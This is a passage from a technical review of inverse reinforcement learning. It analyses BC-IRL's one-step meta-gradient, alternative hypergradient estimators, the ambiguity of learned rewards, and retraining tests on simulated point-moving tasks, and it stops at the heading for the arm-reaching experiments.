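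$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{dL}{d\psi}\bigg|_{\text{data fixed}} + L\sum_{j}\left(\frac{d\theta_j}{d\psi}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\theta_j}\log p(\mathcal{B}_j;\theta_j)\right],$$

where $\mathcal{B}_j$ is the batch that policy $\theta_j$ collects. For example, a reward that draws the arm to an unexplored part of the table produces experience there, and later updates may use it to imitate the expert better. The second term gives the reward credit for this. Automatic differentiation on stored data leaves it out. The term is also very noisy, because it contains the log-probability of the entire batch. Larger batches usually reduce noise in reinforcement learning, but here they increase it.

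PPO adds a complication because it takes all 16 of the arm's gradient steps per update on one batch, and after the first step the policy is no longer the one that collected that batch. PPO weights each advantage by the ratio $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, which corrects for the new action probabilities but not for the new states the arm would visit. A derivative through all 16 steps can therefore be accurate for this update and still differ from the derivative through 16 updates on fresh data.

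### Early studies of short horizons

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, found a similar problem when they tuned learning rates by looking a few steps ahead. With noisy gradients, lowering the learning rate reduces the loss quickly, because it damps random movement in steep directions. It also slows progress in flat directions, where most of the long-term improvement remains. In neural network training, looking 100 steps ahead still gave learning rates several orders of magnitude too small.

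They prove that looking one step ahead is optimal in their quadratic model if the gradients have no noise or if all directions have the same curvature and noise. The reward example above goes wrong even without noise. A learning rate mainly affects how quickly training reaches an optimum, whereas a reward also determines where the optimum is.

Taking more inner steps adds error to the estimated meta-gradient. Liu and colleagues compared estimates of the meta-gradient with its exact value for the same number of inner steps, using small random decision problems and a table of learned bonus rewards, following LIRPG. With one step, plain automatic differentiation did about as well as an estimator with better second derivatives. With five, the better estimator's results still correlated fairly well with the exact gradient, but those from plain automatic differentiation correlated poorly. The one-step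 result shows that the one-step gradient can be estimated well, but it doesn't show whether that gradient resembles the full one.

In the two-action problem with raw rewards of 4 and 0, the expected policy gradient is $4p(1-p)$. This peaks at $p = 0.5$, so its derivative there is zero. Automatic differentiation instead gives $-0.5$ on average, because it treats the sampled actions as fixed. The missing $+0.5$ comes from the change in how often the policy picks each action.

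Vuorio and colleagues disagree with adding this missing term to the Hessian. They argue that a real learner updates on sampled data, so the derivative of the update should treat that data as fixed, and the sampling correction should account for the effect on future data. The disagreement is partly about which derivative to estimate. Liu and colleagues want the derivative through average updates, while Vuorio and colleagues want the derivative of the average result of sampled updates. With large batches the two are nearly equal, and plain automatic differentiation through several updates estimates neither correctly. PPO partly avoids the problem because differentiating its probability ratio twice produces the missing term for actions. The better estimator in Liu and colleagues' experiment uses the same method.

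Liu and colleagues also used three inner steps to learn the discount factor and $\lambda$ on eight Atari games. Without the correction, an agent using the learned values could do worse than an ordinary agent with fixed ones. The correction substantially improved performance with the learned values.

Vuorio and colleagues measured the bias and variance of different gradient estimators on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between actions with unknown rewards. The outer loop learned two learning rates, one for early and one for late training. The one-step estimator without a sampling correction had the lowest variance, but its gradients were about ten times too small. The estimator that covered the agent's whole lifetime and included the correction was unbiased, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher. Differentiating through more steps usually reduced the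 bias.

They then tried a grid world where two objects swapped rewards every 6,400 steps and a small network learned to set the agent's entropy bonus. The agent's performance depended largely on how many steps they differentiated through. The sampling correction helped when this number was small but made learning very slow when it was large. They concluded that none of the estimators was good enough to train complex sets of outer parameters, and a reward network is much more complex than two learning rates.

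### The case for one step

The best direct evidence for the shortcut is that the choice of $K$ made little difference on Szot and colleagues' point-moving task. This fits the argument about flexible rewards, since a simple reward can probably lead the policy to match the expert closely on such an easy task. But the gradients may have differed during training even though final performance was similar, and the test covers only one task, with few competing demands on the reward.

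The comparison also doesn't isolate a single gradient step, because $K$ counts complete PPO updates. The reward gradient at $K=1$ already contains many terms of the series if the program records every gradient step in an update, but only the first term if it records just one, however far the policy moves. Comparing reward gradients with 1, 16 and several hundred recorded steps, all from the same policy and batch size, would show directly how much is lost by recording only one.

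The one-step gradient also has the advantage of low noise. A biased gradient available after every batch can be more useful than an unbiased one that requires a complete training run, provided the biased gradient usually has the right sign.

### Judging a reward over a whole lifetime

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* comes closer to measuring the long-run effect by testing the reward on a series of new agents. Each agent starts with a random policy and trains on the learned reward for a lifetime of many episodes. A lifetime can include thousands of policy updates, too many to differentiate through, so the method stops the derivative after $N$ updates. It adds a second critic, the lifetime value function, which predicts how much task reward the agent will collect in the rest of its lifetime.

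In one experiment, a grid contained three objects, A, B and C, whose values stayed fixed during a lifetime but changed between lifetimes. B was always bad, and either A or C could be best. The learned reward function, which takes the agent's history as input, encouraged the agent to try both A and C and then keep returning to the better one. Replacing the lifetime return with the return of a single episode made the results worse in three of the four environments.

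The reward was learned with actor-critic agents, but it also successfully trained new agents that used Q-learning. This is better evidence for a reusable reward than LIRPG's results, where the reward and policy always trained together. The drawback is that every new agent has to learn the task from the beginning. The gradient is still truncated, so it isn't guaranteed to follow the full hypergradient. The outer objective was the task's own reward rather than an imitation loss.

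### Using the form of the optimal policy

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy has a known form, $\pi^*(a\mid s) = \exp\big((Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s))/\tau\big)$, where the values include the bonus. *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* uses this to avoid the Hessian. Differentiating the logarithm of the policy gives

$$\nabla_\psi\log\pi^*(a\mid s) = \frac{1}{\tau}\big(W(s,a)-U(s)\big),$$

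where $U(s)$ is again the discounted sum of future reward gradients, and $W(s,a)$ is the same sum when the first action is $a$. For a log-probability imitation loss, the full hypergradient is therefore the average of $-(W-U)/\tau$ over the expert's actions.

In the two-action example at $\tau = 1$, $W-U$ for the parameter $r_1$ is 0.5 if the expert picks action 1 and $-0.5$ otherwise. The average is $0.8\times0.5 - 0.2\times0.5 = 0.3$, and the minus sign makes it $-0.3$, as before.

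The policy still has to be close to optimal for the current reward, so the method runs many policy updates before each reward update. If the policy network cannot represent the exponential form, the gradient has an error that more data will not remove.

For complete expert trajectories, the formula simplifies further because the values of $U$ at intermediate states cancel, leaving the expert's total reward gradient minus the policy's. This difference is the gradient used in the maximum-entropy method, so that method's gradient is the full hypergradient of an imitation loss when the policy is exactly optimal. Computing it doesn't require differentiating through a policy update, so it also works with SAC.

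### Limiting how far the reward moves

Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, use the same gradient and try to guarantee that no reward update makes the expert's actions less likely. They note that BC-IRL has no such guarantee. Their method keeps the current policy fixed, estimates how much a new reward would improve the likelihood, and subtracts a penalty $C\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the largest change in the reward of any state-action pair. This gives a lower bound on the true likelihood. Choosing the reward with the highest bound never reduces the likelihood if the algorithm finds the exact optimal policy each time.

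Following the guarantee literally, however, means never changing the reward. The estimated improvement is at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because the expert's and the policy's discounted visits each sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The constant $C$ is at least $2|\mathcal{A}|/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions, so the penalty always exceeds the improvement. With four actions, rewards between −1 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the improvement is at most $200\epsilon$ and the penalty is about 2.7 billion times $\epsilon$. The best choice is therefore always to keep the old reward, so the likelihood trivially never falls.

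The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces $C$ with a much smaller adjustable coefficient and the exact optimal policy with several rounds of SAC. The guarantee doesn't cover PIRO, but the experiments are encouraging. Chen and colleagues compared it with twelve other imitation methods on nine simulated tasks, using a single expert trajectory for eight of them. PIRO had the highest return, averaged over five runs, on eight of the nine tasks. Its return on Ant was 5,967, compared with 5,383 for the next best method and 5,926 for the expert. They didn't test BC-IRL, so these results don't show how PIRO compares with it.

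### Two policies in place of a Hessian

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the policy's response by training two policies at once. One maximises the learned reward. The other maximises the learned reward minus $w$ times the outer loss, where $w$ is a small number. For an imitation loss, the second policy is slightly closer to the expert. The gradient for the reward is

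$$\frac{1}{w}\Big(\nabla_\psi J(\text{first policy}) - \nabla_\psi J(\text{second policy})\Big),$$

plus any direct effect of $\psi$ on the outer loss. Each term is just a sum of reward gradients along that policy's trajectories. The update raises the reward where the second policy goes more often and lowers it where the first one does.

This formula gives the right answer in the example where the sign was wrong. The first policy stays at $(0,0)$, and the second settles at $(10w, -0.2w)$. Since $\nabla_\psi J = \theta_1+\theta_2$, the formula gives $(0 - 9.8w)/w = -9.8$.

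Dividing by $w$ also magnifies noise. At $w = 0.01$, any independent error in the two estimates becomes 100 times as large. The algorithm gradually reduces $w$ while updating the reward, both policies and their critics together, with the smallest steps for the reward.

Zeng and colleagues prove that, in problems with finitely many states and actions, it approaches a stationary point, where the full hypergradient is zero. Their proof assumes that the policy Hessian is invertible at every parameter setting. The lookup-table softmax policies in their analysis violate this assumption, because adding the same number to every action's parameter in a state does not change the policy. Fixing one parameter per state removes this redundancy, but the curvature can still be zero, as it is at $\theta \approx 1.54$ with two equally rewarded actions and an entropy bonus. The hypergradient requires an invertible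 Hessian only at the optimum, so the proof may be repairable.

They also tested the method on language models, using four-layer transformers for both the reward and the policy. The task was to write tweets with positive sentiment, with a rule-based sentiment scorer standing in for human preferences. Their method produced more positive tweets than an algorithm that alternates between reward and policy updates but ignores how the policy will respond to the reward. It also did better than the standard approach of training the reward model once and then freezing it. These results support accounting for the policy's response, but the experiment did not include a one-step meta-gradient, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit a single step would capture.

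In *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) reduce the noise by evaluating both policies on the same trajectories, with weights to account for their different action probabilities. The errors then largely cancel as the policies get closer. They also drop the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, a common assumption in earlier proofs that the return has a noticeable slope unless the policy is close to optimal. They give an example of a smooth policy that violates this condition by getting stuck at a suboptimal point. Their proof covers specially constructed neural policies that stay near a reference policy, with a critic built on fixed features.

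### Scoring the outcome of a training run

In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) avoid differentiating the learner altogether. They judge a reward by the average outer loss of the policy that a fixed learning algorithm returns, optimal or not. Their setting also allows constraints on the policy, such as a safety limit.

During training, the method replaces each reward with a random one that has the same average. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the learner receives either $+2R$ or $-2R$, with probabilities set by the reward model. For a reward of 0.5 with $R = 1$, the learner gets $+2$ with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375, which averages 0.5. The reward parameters $\psi$ affect training only through these probabilities, so once the random draws are known, the final policy does not depend on $\psi$.

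The gradient is an average over runs. Each run contributes its final loss minus a baseline, multiplied by the sum of the log-probability gradients of all its draws. If runs in which a certain state gave a reward of $+2$ tend to end with a better imitator, the method raises the reward for that state. The gradient accounts for every inner step and for the states the policy visits as it changes. In principle, the method also works with clipping, Adam, or a learner whose policy update contains only the critic.

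Credit for a single final score has to be divided among a huge number of random draws. For the arm, one complete run has about a million rewards and would produce one noisy gradient for the 1,500 reward parameters, while BC-IRL makes about 244 reward updates with the same amount of experience. Saxena and Aggarwal's bound on the gradient's mean squared size grows in proportion to the length of the run.

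The table compares how much experience the proofs require to reduce the squared norm of the hypergradient to about $\epsilon$, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Experience needed | Increase if $\epsilon$ is ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
| Gaur and colleagues | $\epsilon^{-2}$ | 100 times |
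| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | $\epsilon^{-3}$ | 1,000 times |
| Saxena and Aggarwal, equal accuracy at both levels | $\epsilon^{-8}$ | 100 million times |
| Zeng and colleagues, entropy bonus reduced to zero | $\epsilon^{-10}$ | 10 billion times |

These rates are upper bounds under different assumptions, so they don't show which method is fastest in practice. A small hypergradient doesn't guarantee a good reward, since the outer loss may have several stationary points. Of the methods in the table, only the one based on the form of the optimal policy has a proof that covers continuous actions such as the arm's joint velocities.

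## What a settled reward says about the expert's aims

Suppose that BC-IRL has settled, so that the reward and the policy have stopped changing and the imitation loss is as low as it can go. The reward can still misrepresent what the expert prefers. The two-action example, in which the expert picks action 1 in 80% of cases, shows why.

### Equal rewards for unequal choices

In that example the policy update is $\alpha\, p(1-p)(r_1-r_2)$. The reward stops changing when $p$, the probability of action 1, reaches 0.8. At that probability the policy stops changing only if $r_1 = r_2$. The settled reward is therefore the same for both actions, although the expert picks action 1 four times as often as action 2.

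A new policy trained on this reward starts at 50% and stays there. Its imitation loss is 0.693, the same as before training, while the co-trained policy's loss is 0.500. The expert's preference ended up in the policy's parameters, which BC-IRL keeps from round to round. Once the policy is at 80%, the best reward for the next update is one that doesn't change it. If each candidate reward were scored by fully training a new policy on it, equal rewards would score badly.

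### Circling

The example doesn't actually reach this point. Let $d = r_1 - r_2$ be the reward gap, and let $x$ be the distance of the policy's log-odds $\theta$ from $\ln 4$, which corresponds to 80%. Near the stationary point $p(1-p)$ is 0.16, and one round is approximately

$$x' = x + 0.16\,\alpha\, d, \qquad d' = d - 2\alpha\beta\,(0.16)^2\, x'.$$

The 2 appears because $r_1$ and $r_2$ move in opposite directions. Written as a matrix acting on $(x, d)$, the round is

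$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.16\,\alpha \\ -2\alpha\beta(0.16)^2 & 1 - 2\alpha^2\beta(0.16)^3 \end{pmatrix},$$

whose determinant is exactly 1 for any step sizes. At $\alpha = \beta = 1$ its eigenvalues are complex with absolute value 1, so to this approximation the reward and policy circle the stationary point without getting closer. A small circle takes about 69 rounds.

The cause is a delay. When the policy reaches 80%, the reward gap is still positive, so the policy overshoots. The outer loop then reduces the gap, but the policy doesn't turn back until the gap is negative, and it overshoots again on the way down. If the policy steps are small, the sum $L + d^2/(4\beta)$ stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum, so the imitation loss $L$ can fall only while the gap $d$ grows in size, and the gap can shrink only while the loss rises.

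The table follows the example from its original starting point, with both step sizes equal to 1. This circle is large, so it takes more than 69 rounds.

| Round (approximate) | Probability of action 1 | Reward gap $r_1 - r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.80 | +0.9 |
| 75 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 140 | 0.80 | −0.9 |
| 150 | 0.50 | 0 |

The policy matches the expert perfectly around rounds 11 and 140, and the imitation loss is at its minimum both times. But the reward at round 11 favours action 1, while the reward at round 140 favours action 2, which the expert usually avoids. A new policy fully trained on either reward would always choose the action that reward favours. Averaging the reward over a full circle recovers the equal rewards, because the positive and negative gaps cancel.

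### What an entropy bonus changes

With an entropy bonus of weight $\tau$, the policy update becomes

$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha\, p(1-p)\,(r_1 - r_2 - \tau\theta).$$

The policy now stops at the optimum given earlier, $\theta = (r_1-r_2)/\tau$, so holding it at 80% requires a reward gap of $\tau \ln 4$, or about $1.39\tau$. The settled reward does record the preference, because the bonus keeps pushing the policy towards 50% and the reward has to counteract that.

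The bonus also damps the circling by lowering the determinant to $1 - 0.16\,\alpha\tau$. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.1$, each circle is about 57% as wide as the one before. At $\tau = 1$, the distance from the stationary point shrinks by about 8% per round, and almost no circling remains. Damping alone would not be enough, because shrinking the rewards slightly towards zero on every round also stops the circling, but the reward still settles at a gap of zero.

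The size of the gap means little without $\tau$. A new policy trained on the settled reward with the same bonus picks action 1 in 80% of choices. That share is 94% with half the bonus, 67% with twice the bonus, and 100% with no bonus. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, notes more generally that the scale of a reward cannot be separated from the scale of the randomness using behaviour alone.

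The reason for the expert's randomness is also open. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, proves that an agent with an entropy bonus behaves exactly like one without the bonus that receives a private random shock to the value of each action, if the shocks follow a particular distribution. So an expert who picks action 2 a fifth of the time may like variety, or action 2 may really have been the better choice on those occasions, for reasons the recordings don't contain.

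### How far the example carries

The example has only one state, so the policy cannot make up for a poor reward in one state with a good one in another. It also uses exact gradients. With sampled gradients, the size of the circle would wander, because without a bonus nothing restores it.

The expert's randomness matters most. If the expert always picks action 1, the policy keeps moving towards 100% and the gap never turns negative. Because the sum above is constant, the gap settles near $2\sqrt{\ln 2}$, about 1.67, when policy steps are small and $\beta = 1$. The reward then has the right sign without any bonus, but its size depends on the policy's starting point and on $\beta$.

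Joint velocities are different again, because a reward can peak at the expert's velocity. A policy centred on that peak stays there, so the reward can settle while still favouring the expert's velocity over others. The peak's curvature damps the circling, as the entropy bonus does. A state-only reward like the arm's can produce such a peak indirectly, through the states that each velocity leads to. But a policy that already matches the expert would also stay where it is under a completely flat reward, so the match doesn't show which kind of reward the method has found.

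### The rewards that fit equally well

More training or a better optimiser would not settle the matter, because the expert's behaviour is compatible with many rewards. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all of them for an expert who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. If $\pi$ is the expert's policy, known exactly in every state, the rewards that produce it are

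$$r(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[v(s')\mid s,a\right],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state. Whatever function one picks turns out to be the value function under the resulting reward. The last two terms are potential-based shaping with potential $-v$. With a single state and a single step, the formula gives the gap of $\tau\ln 4$ found above.

With 100 states and four actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy has only three independent probabilities per state, or 300 in all, which leaves 100 degrees of freedom in the reward.

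Choosing $v = 0$ gives the reward $\tau\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses as a standard representative of the whole family. This reward only records how often the expert takes each action. Every state has value zero under it, whatever the transition probabilities are, so an agent trained on it with the same bonus copies the expert's old action probabilities even after someone moves the walls. The reward therefore transfers no better than a cloned policy, even though it fits the recordings perfectly.

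Whether such ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, group rewards by the data they would produce, and separately by the result they would give in the intended use. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result. A designer can ignore shaping when looking for the best policy for the original environment, but usually not when planning to change that environment.

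Suppose crossing a patch of ice succeeds half the time. A reward of 2 for success and 0 for slipping has the same average as a reward of 1 for either outcome, so the two rewards produce the same behaviour. If someone then salts the ice and every crossing succeeds, crossing is worth 2 under the first reward and 1 under the second. Switching from the first reward to the second moves reward between possible next states while keeping the average from before the salting. Skalse and colleagues list this kind of switch as a source of ambiguity separate from shaping and scaling.

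The expert's policy narrows down the reward much further when the reward depends only on the state, as the arm's does. Two such rewards can fit the same policy only if their functions $v$ differ by some $w(s)$ whose expected next value is the same whichever action the agent takes. The arm's actions lead to different joint positions, so $w$ can't vary much. This supports Szot and colleagues' choice to leave actions out of the reward, but only if the expert's policy is known across the whole state space.

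State-only rewards can still be ambiguous, as Cao and colleagues show in a proof. A robot on a chessboard that must move to a neighbouring square every turn alternates between black and white. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every white one doesn't change its behaviour, because each gain on black cancels against the discounted loss on the next white square. Recordings of that behaviour therefore can't rule out the altered reward. But if the robot later gains the ability to stand still, waiting on a black square earns an extra 1 per turn, for a discounted total of 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

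### States that no recording reaches

The formula also assumes that the expert visits every state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves, for continuous states and actions, that without this assumption behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes to state-action pairs that the optimal policy never visits. In practice, the arm's reward is much less determined than this, because the recordings contain only a small sample of the pairs that the expert's policy could visit.

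In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) found a reward with this kind of hidden error. An agent in a small grid had to reach a goal block that appeared in one of two corners, and the true reward was 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise. They trained a network to predict this reward from an expert's moves. Editing the input images showed that the network gave roughly 0 if a goal block was visible anywhere and 1 if none was. The two rules agree on the expert's moves because the agent covers the block when it arrives.

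New policies trained on the learned reward did almost as well as policies trained on the true one, even in a grid with two goals, where the learned reward's values were quite different from the true values. Michaud and colleagues also describe a grid in which the learned reward would fail. If some object made the goal blocks disappear, the learned reward would send the agent to that object. Their network was trained on the true reward for every move, which is more information than demonstrations provide, and it still learned the wrong rule. Retraining policies successfully in familiar surroundings would not have exposed this error.

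### When harmless shaping biases a gradient

Shaping doesn't change the agent's behaviour, but it can still cause errors in calculations that use the learned reward. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* gives the clearest case. A *leader* sets some feature of the environment, such as the insulation of a building, and a *follower* learns the best policy for that environment. The leader doesn't know the follower's reward, so it has to infer it from the follower's behaviour. To improve the setting, the leader needs the derivative of its own return with respect to that setting, which must account for how the setting changes the follower's policy.

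That effect depends on the follower's value function. If a change makes the follower more likely to land in state X than in state Y, its response depends on how much more it values X. Shaping with a potential $\Phi$ subtracts $\Phi$ from every state's value. The shaped reward compensates for this exactly in the current environment, but not once the transition probabilities change.

For example, suppose that from a starting state, action 1 leads to X with probability $q$ and otherwise to Y, while action 2 always leads to Y. The follower's true reward is zero everywhere, the entropy weight is 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the follower picks each action half the time whatever $q$ is. Suppose also that the inferred reward contains shaping with $\Phi(X) = 1$ and $\Phi = 0$ elsewhere. Action 1 gets an extra immediate reward of $0.9q$, but the value of X falls to −1, which lowers the action's value by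 $0.9q$. The two effects cancel, so the follower still appears indifferent. But if the leader holds this reward fixed and differentiates with respect to $q$, only the second effect changes, so the derivative of action 1's value is −0.9. The leader would predict that raising $q$ by 0.1 lowers the probability of action 1 to about 48%, when in fact it stays at 50%.

This bias arises when a designer uses the finished reward to predict how the agent would respond to a new workspace or a different machine. It doesn't affect BC-IRL's reward gradient, because the outer loop changes the reward while keeping the environment fixed.

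Observing the same expert in several environments can remove the ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in a suitable way. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions. The leader's problem already provides this variety, since each new setting creates a new environment to which the follower adapts.

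The *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient* paper uses this for rewards of the form $\omega^\top f(s,b)$, where $f$ is a known list of features, $b$ is the follower's action and $\omega$ is a list of unknown weights. In environment $k$, inverse reinforcement learning returns some weights $\omega_k$ that are right in certain directions and arbitrary in the others. A matrix $\Sigma_k$, which measures how much the expected future features vary with the follower's choice of action, separates the two: it sends the arbitrary directions to zero. The method then solves

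$$\Big(\sum_k \Sigma_k\Big)\,\omega = \sum_k \Sigma_k\,\omega_k.$$

Each estimate counts only in the directions that its environment determines. For instance, if one environment shows that two weights add up to 3 and another shows that they differ by 1, the weights must be 2 and 1. The paper proves that the shaping bias cancels once the environments together determine every direction except a constant added to the reward, which does not affect the gradient.

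In a two-state test where the true reward was zero, the leader's best setting was 0.5. The leader reached it with the combined estimates, but not with a single estimate throughout. A harder test simulated a building with eight heating zones. With a single estimate, the gradient grew to around $10^7$, compared with around 10 for the combined method, and the leader did much worse. This second comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the shaping bias, because the combined method also discards directions that the data determine poorly, which by itself keeps the gradient small.

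In a task with a few discrete states, the gradient pointed in nearly the right direction even though the learned and true rewards correlated only weakly. The paper attributes the weak correlation to rarely visited states.

The theorem assumes a follower that behaves optimally, a linear reward and the right features. The arm's reward is a neural network, and all 100 recordings come from one arm with the same physics. The target moves between reaches, but that only changes the state, which includes the target's location. BC-IRL's updates don't add variety either, because they change the learned reward and not the expert's recordings.

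### The expert's actions, the expert's aims and the designer's aims

So far we have assumed that the expert maximises some reward perfectly, apart from some randomness, but real experts also have habits. Suppose the operator who recorded the reaches used to work at a bench with a post on the left. The post is gone and the direct path on the left is faster, but the operator still swings the arm round to the right in 80% of reaches. The operator and the designer both want the arm to reach the target quickly.

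This is the two-action example again, with action 1 as the detour and action 2 as the direct path. A policy that copies the habit has an imitation loss of 0.500. A policy that takes the direct path 90% of the time serves both people better, but its loss is 1.86. Because the outer loop minimises this loss, it changes the reward in favour of the detour. With an entropy bonus, the detour's reward ends up $1.39\tau$ higher than the direct path's.

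As Gleave and Toyer explain, the entropy bonus lets the model treat an expert's suboptimal actions as random mistakes. It doesn't help to recognise the habit, because under this model the more frequent of two actions is always the more valuable one. If the operator took the detour in only 20% of reaches, the learned reward would rank the two paths correctly. Above 50%, it would rank the detour higher. More recordings of the same operator would only make the estimate of the habit more precise.

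A good fit also doesn't reveal whether the learned reward is the expert's own. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that any policy which gives every action some probability is optimal for some reward with an entropy bonus. If the expert doesn't choose as the model assumes, the method still returns a well-defined reward, but it need not be the expert's. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* warns that when the model leaves out something that affected the choice, the learned reward can include the expert's beliefs and constraints. Here the operator's outdated belief about the post would appear in the reward as a dislike of the left side of the bench, and a new policy might avoid that side even for targets where the detour makes no sense.

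A learner can misread the expert's aims even when the expert makes no mistakes. Michaud and colleagues describe a case in which a brake light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the learner comes to reward braking when the light is on. The driver braked correctly and for good reasons, but the learned reward depends on a side effect of braking.

Even a method that recovered the expert's aims perfectly would give the designer the wrong reward if the designer and the expert wanted different things. Suppose the operator has to repair the arm and moves it slowly to spare the joints, while the designer wants fast reaches and would gladly accept more wear. A reward that favours slow movement would then describe the operator's aims correctly, but the operator's recordings contain no information about how much wear the designer would accept for speed.

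## Experiments on robot control and language models

A policy can match the expert under a learned reward that would be useless for training any other policy. A *retraining test* evaluates the reward by itself by freezing it, training a new policy on it from scratch, and measuring how well that policy does the task. Szot and colleagues ran this test on three kinds of simulated task: moving a point across a plane, reaching with the robot arm, and positioning three robot fingers.

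The expert in all three was a neural network trained with PPO on a hand-written reward. Its demonstrations are unusually clean because it has no habits or outdated beliefs. A learner with a similar network can probably match such an expert almost exactly, and the one-step gradient is safest when such a match is possible.

### Moving a point to a goal

In the simplest task, a point has five steps to reach a goal at the centre of a plane. BC-IRL and four maximum-entropy methods each learned a reward from four recorded paths, one from each corner. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) uses the classifier described earlier. Guided cost learning (GCL) estimates $Z$ from the policy's trajectories, and f-IRL matches the distribution of states that the expert visits. The fourth method is an exact version that computes $Z$ by dividing the plane into a grid.

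New policies were then trained on each frozen reward for five million steps, starting either from the original positions or from new ones that don't overlap with them. The table gives the squared distance to the goal at the end of an attempt, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Co-trained policy | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 ± 0.01 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
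| AIRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.03 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| GCL | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

GCL shows why the retraining test matters. Its co-trained policy finished exactly on the goal, but new policies trained on the same reward from the same starting positions did worse than those of any other method.

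BC-IRL's reward worked well in every column. Plotted over the plane, it rises smoothly toward the goal from every point. AIRL's reward is high along the four recorded paths, which form an X, and low elsewhere.

The gap between 0.04 and 0.53 is less reliable than it appears, however. Szot and colleagues label the ± figures as standard errors, but the standard error of non-negative numbers can't exceed their mean, so AIRL's 0.78 can't be one. If it is the standard deviation across the three runs, one run must have ended at about 1.43 and the other two must have averaged about 0.08, as they did from the original starting positions. The exact maximum-entropy result has the same pattern, with two runs very close to the goal and one at about 1.08. If so, the advantage over these two methods comes mostly from one failed run each. GCL and f-IRL, by contrast, failed consistently.

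Longer training also helped AIRL. After 15 million steps instead of five million, its new policies reached 0.08 ± 0.01 from the new starting positions. All four recorded paths end at the goal, so AIRL's reward does peak near there. But the reward is nearly flat away from the X, so a new policy has to find the high-reward region by chance.

### An obstacle in the way

The second version of the task puts an obstacle between the point and the goal. Every attempt starts in the top right corner and lasts 50 steps, and there are 100 recorded paths. The results are much less favourable to BC-IRL.

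| Method | Co-trained policy | New policy, original starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.08 ± 0.00 | 0.62 ± 0.60 | 0.79 ± 0.65 |
| AIRL | 0.62 ± 0.50 | 1.42 ± 0.17 | 1.42 ± 0.18 |
| Exact maximum entropy | none | 1.07 ± 0.39 | 0.83 ± 0.01 |
| f-IRL | 0.41 ± 0.35 | 0.61 ± 0.33 | 1.53 ± 0.24 |
| GCL | 1.30 ± 0.71 | 2.02 ± 0.18 | 2.01 ± 0.18 |

The policy that BC-IRL trained alongside the reward solved the task, with a squared distance of 0.08 in every run. The same rewards were much less reliable for training new policies, even from the original starting positions. If ± is again the standard deviation across runs, at least one of the three new policies ended at a squared distance of about 1.2 or more, and at least one ended at about 0.3 or less.

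BC-IRL had the lowest average from the new starting positions, and Szot and colleagues conclude that it again generalises better than the other methods. But its average of 0.79 has a spread of 0.65 over three runs, so it can't be distinguished from the 0.83 of exact maximum entropy. f-IRL did as well as BC-IRL from the original starting positions. BC-IRL has a clear advantage only in its co-trained policy, which a designer who wants a reusable reward doesn't need.

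Part of the drop may come from shorter training, since the new policies trained for five million steps and reward learning took 15 million. The reward may also have come to suit the particular policy it was trained with. Task length may matter too, because at the settings in the earlier table of critic weights, a fixed critic blocks more than 90% of the effect of a reward that comes 49 steps after an action. The experiment can't separate these causes because it changed the length, the obstacle and the starting positions together.

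On the same task, Szot and colleagues compared the learned reward with two hand-written ones. A reward given only for reaching the goal failed because new policies never got any closer to it. The other reward, the decrease in distance to the goal at each step, $d_{t-1} - d_t$, trained better policies than the learned reward did, even though it is a single line of code and does not account for the obstacle. The experiments therefore give no reason to learn a reward for tasks where a designer can write one like this.

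### Reaching with the arm

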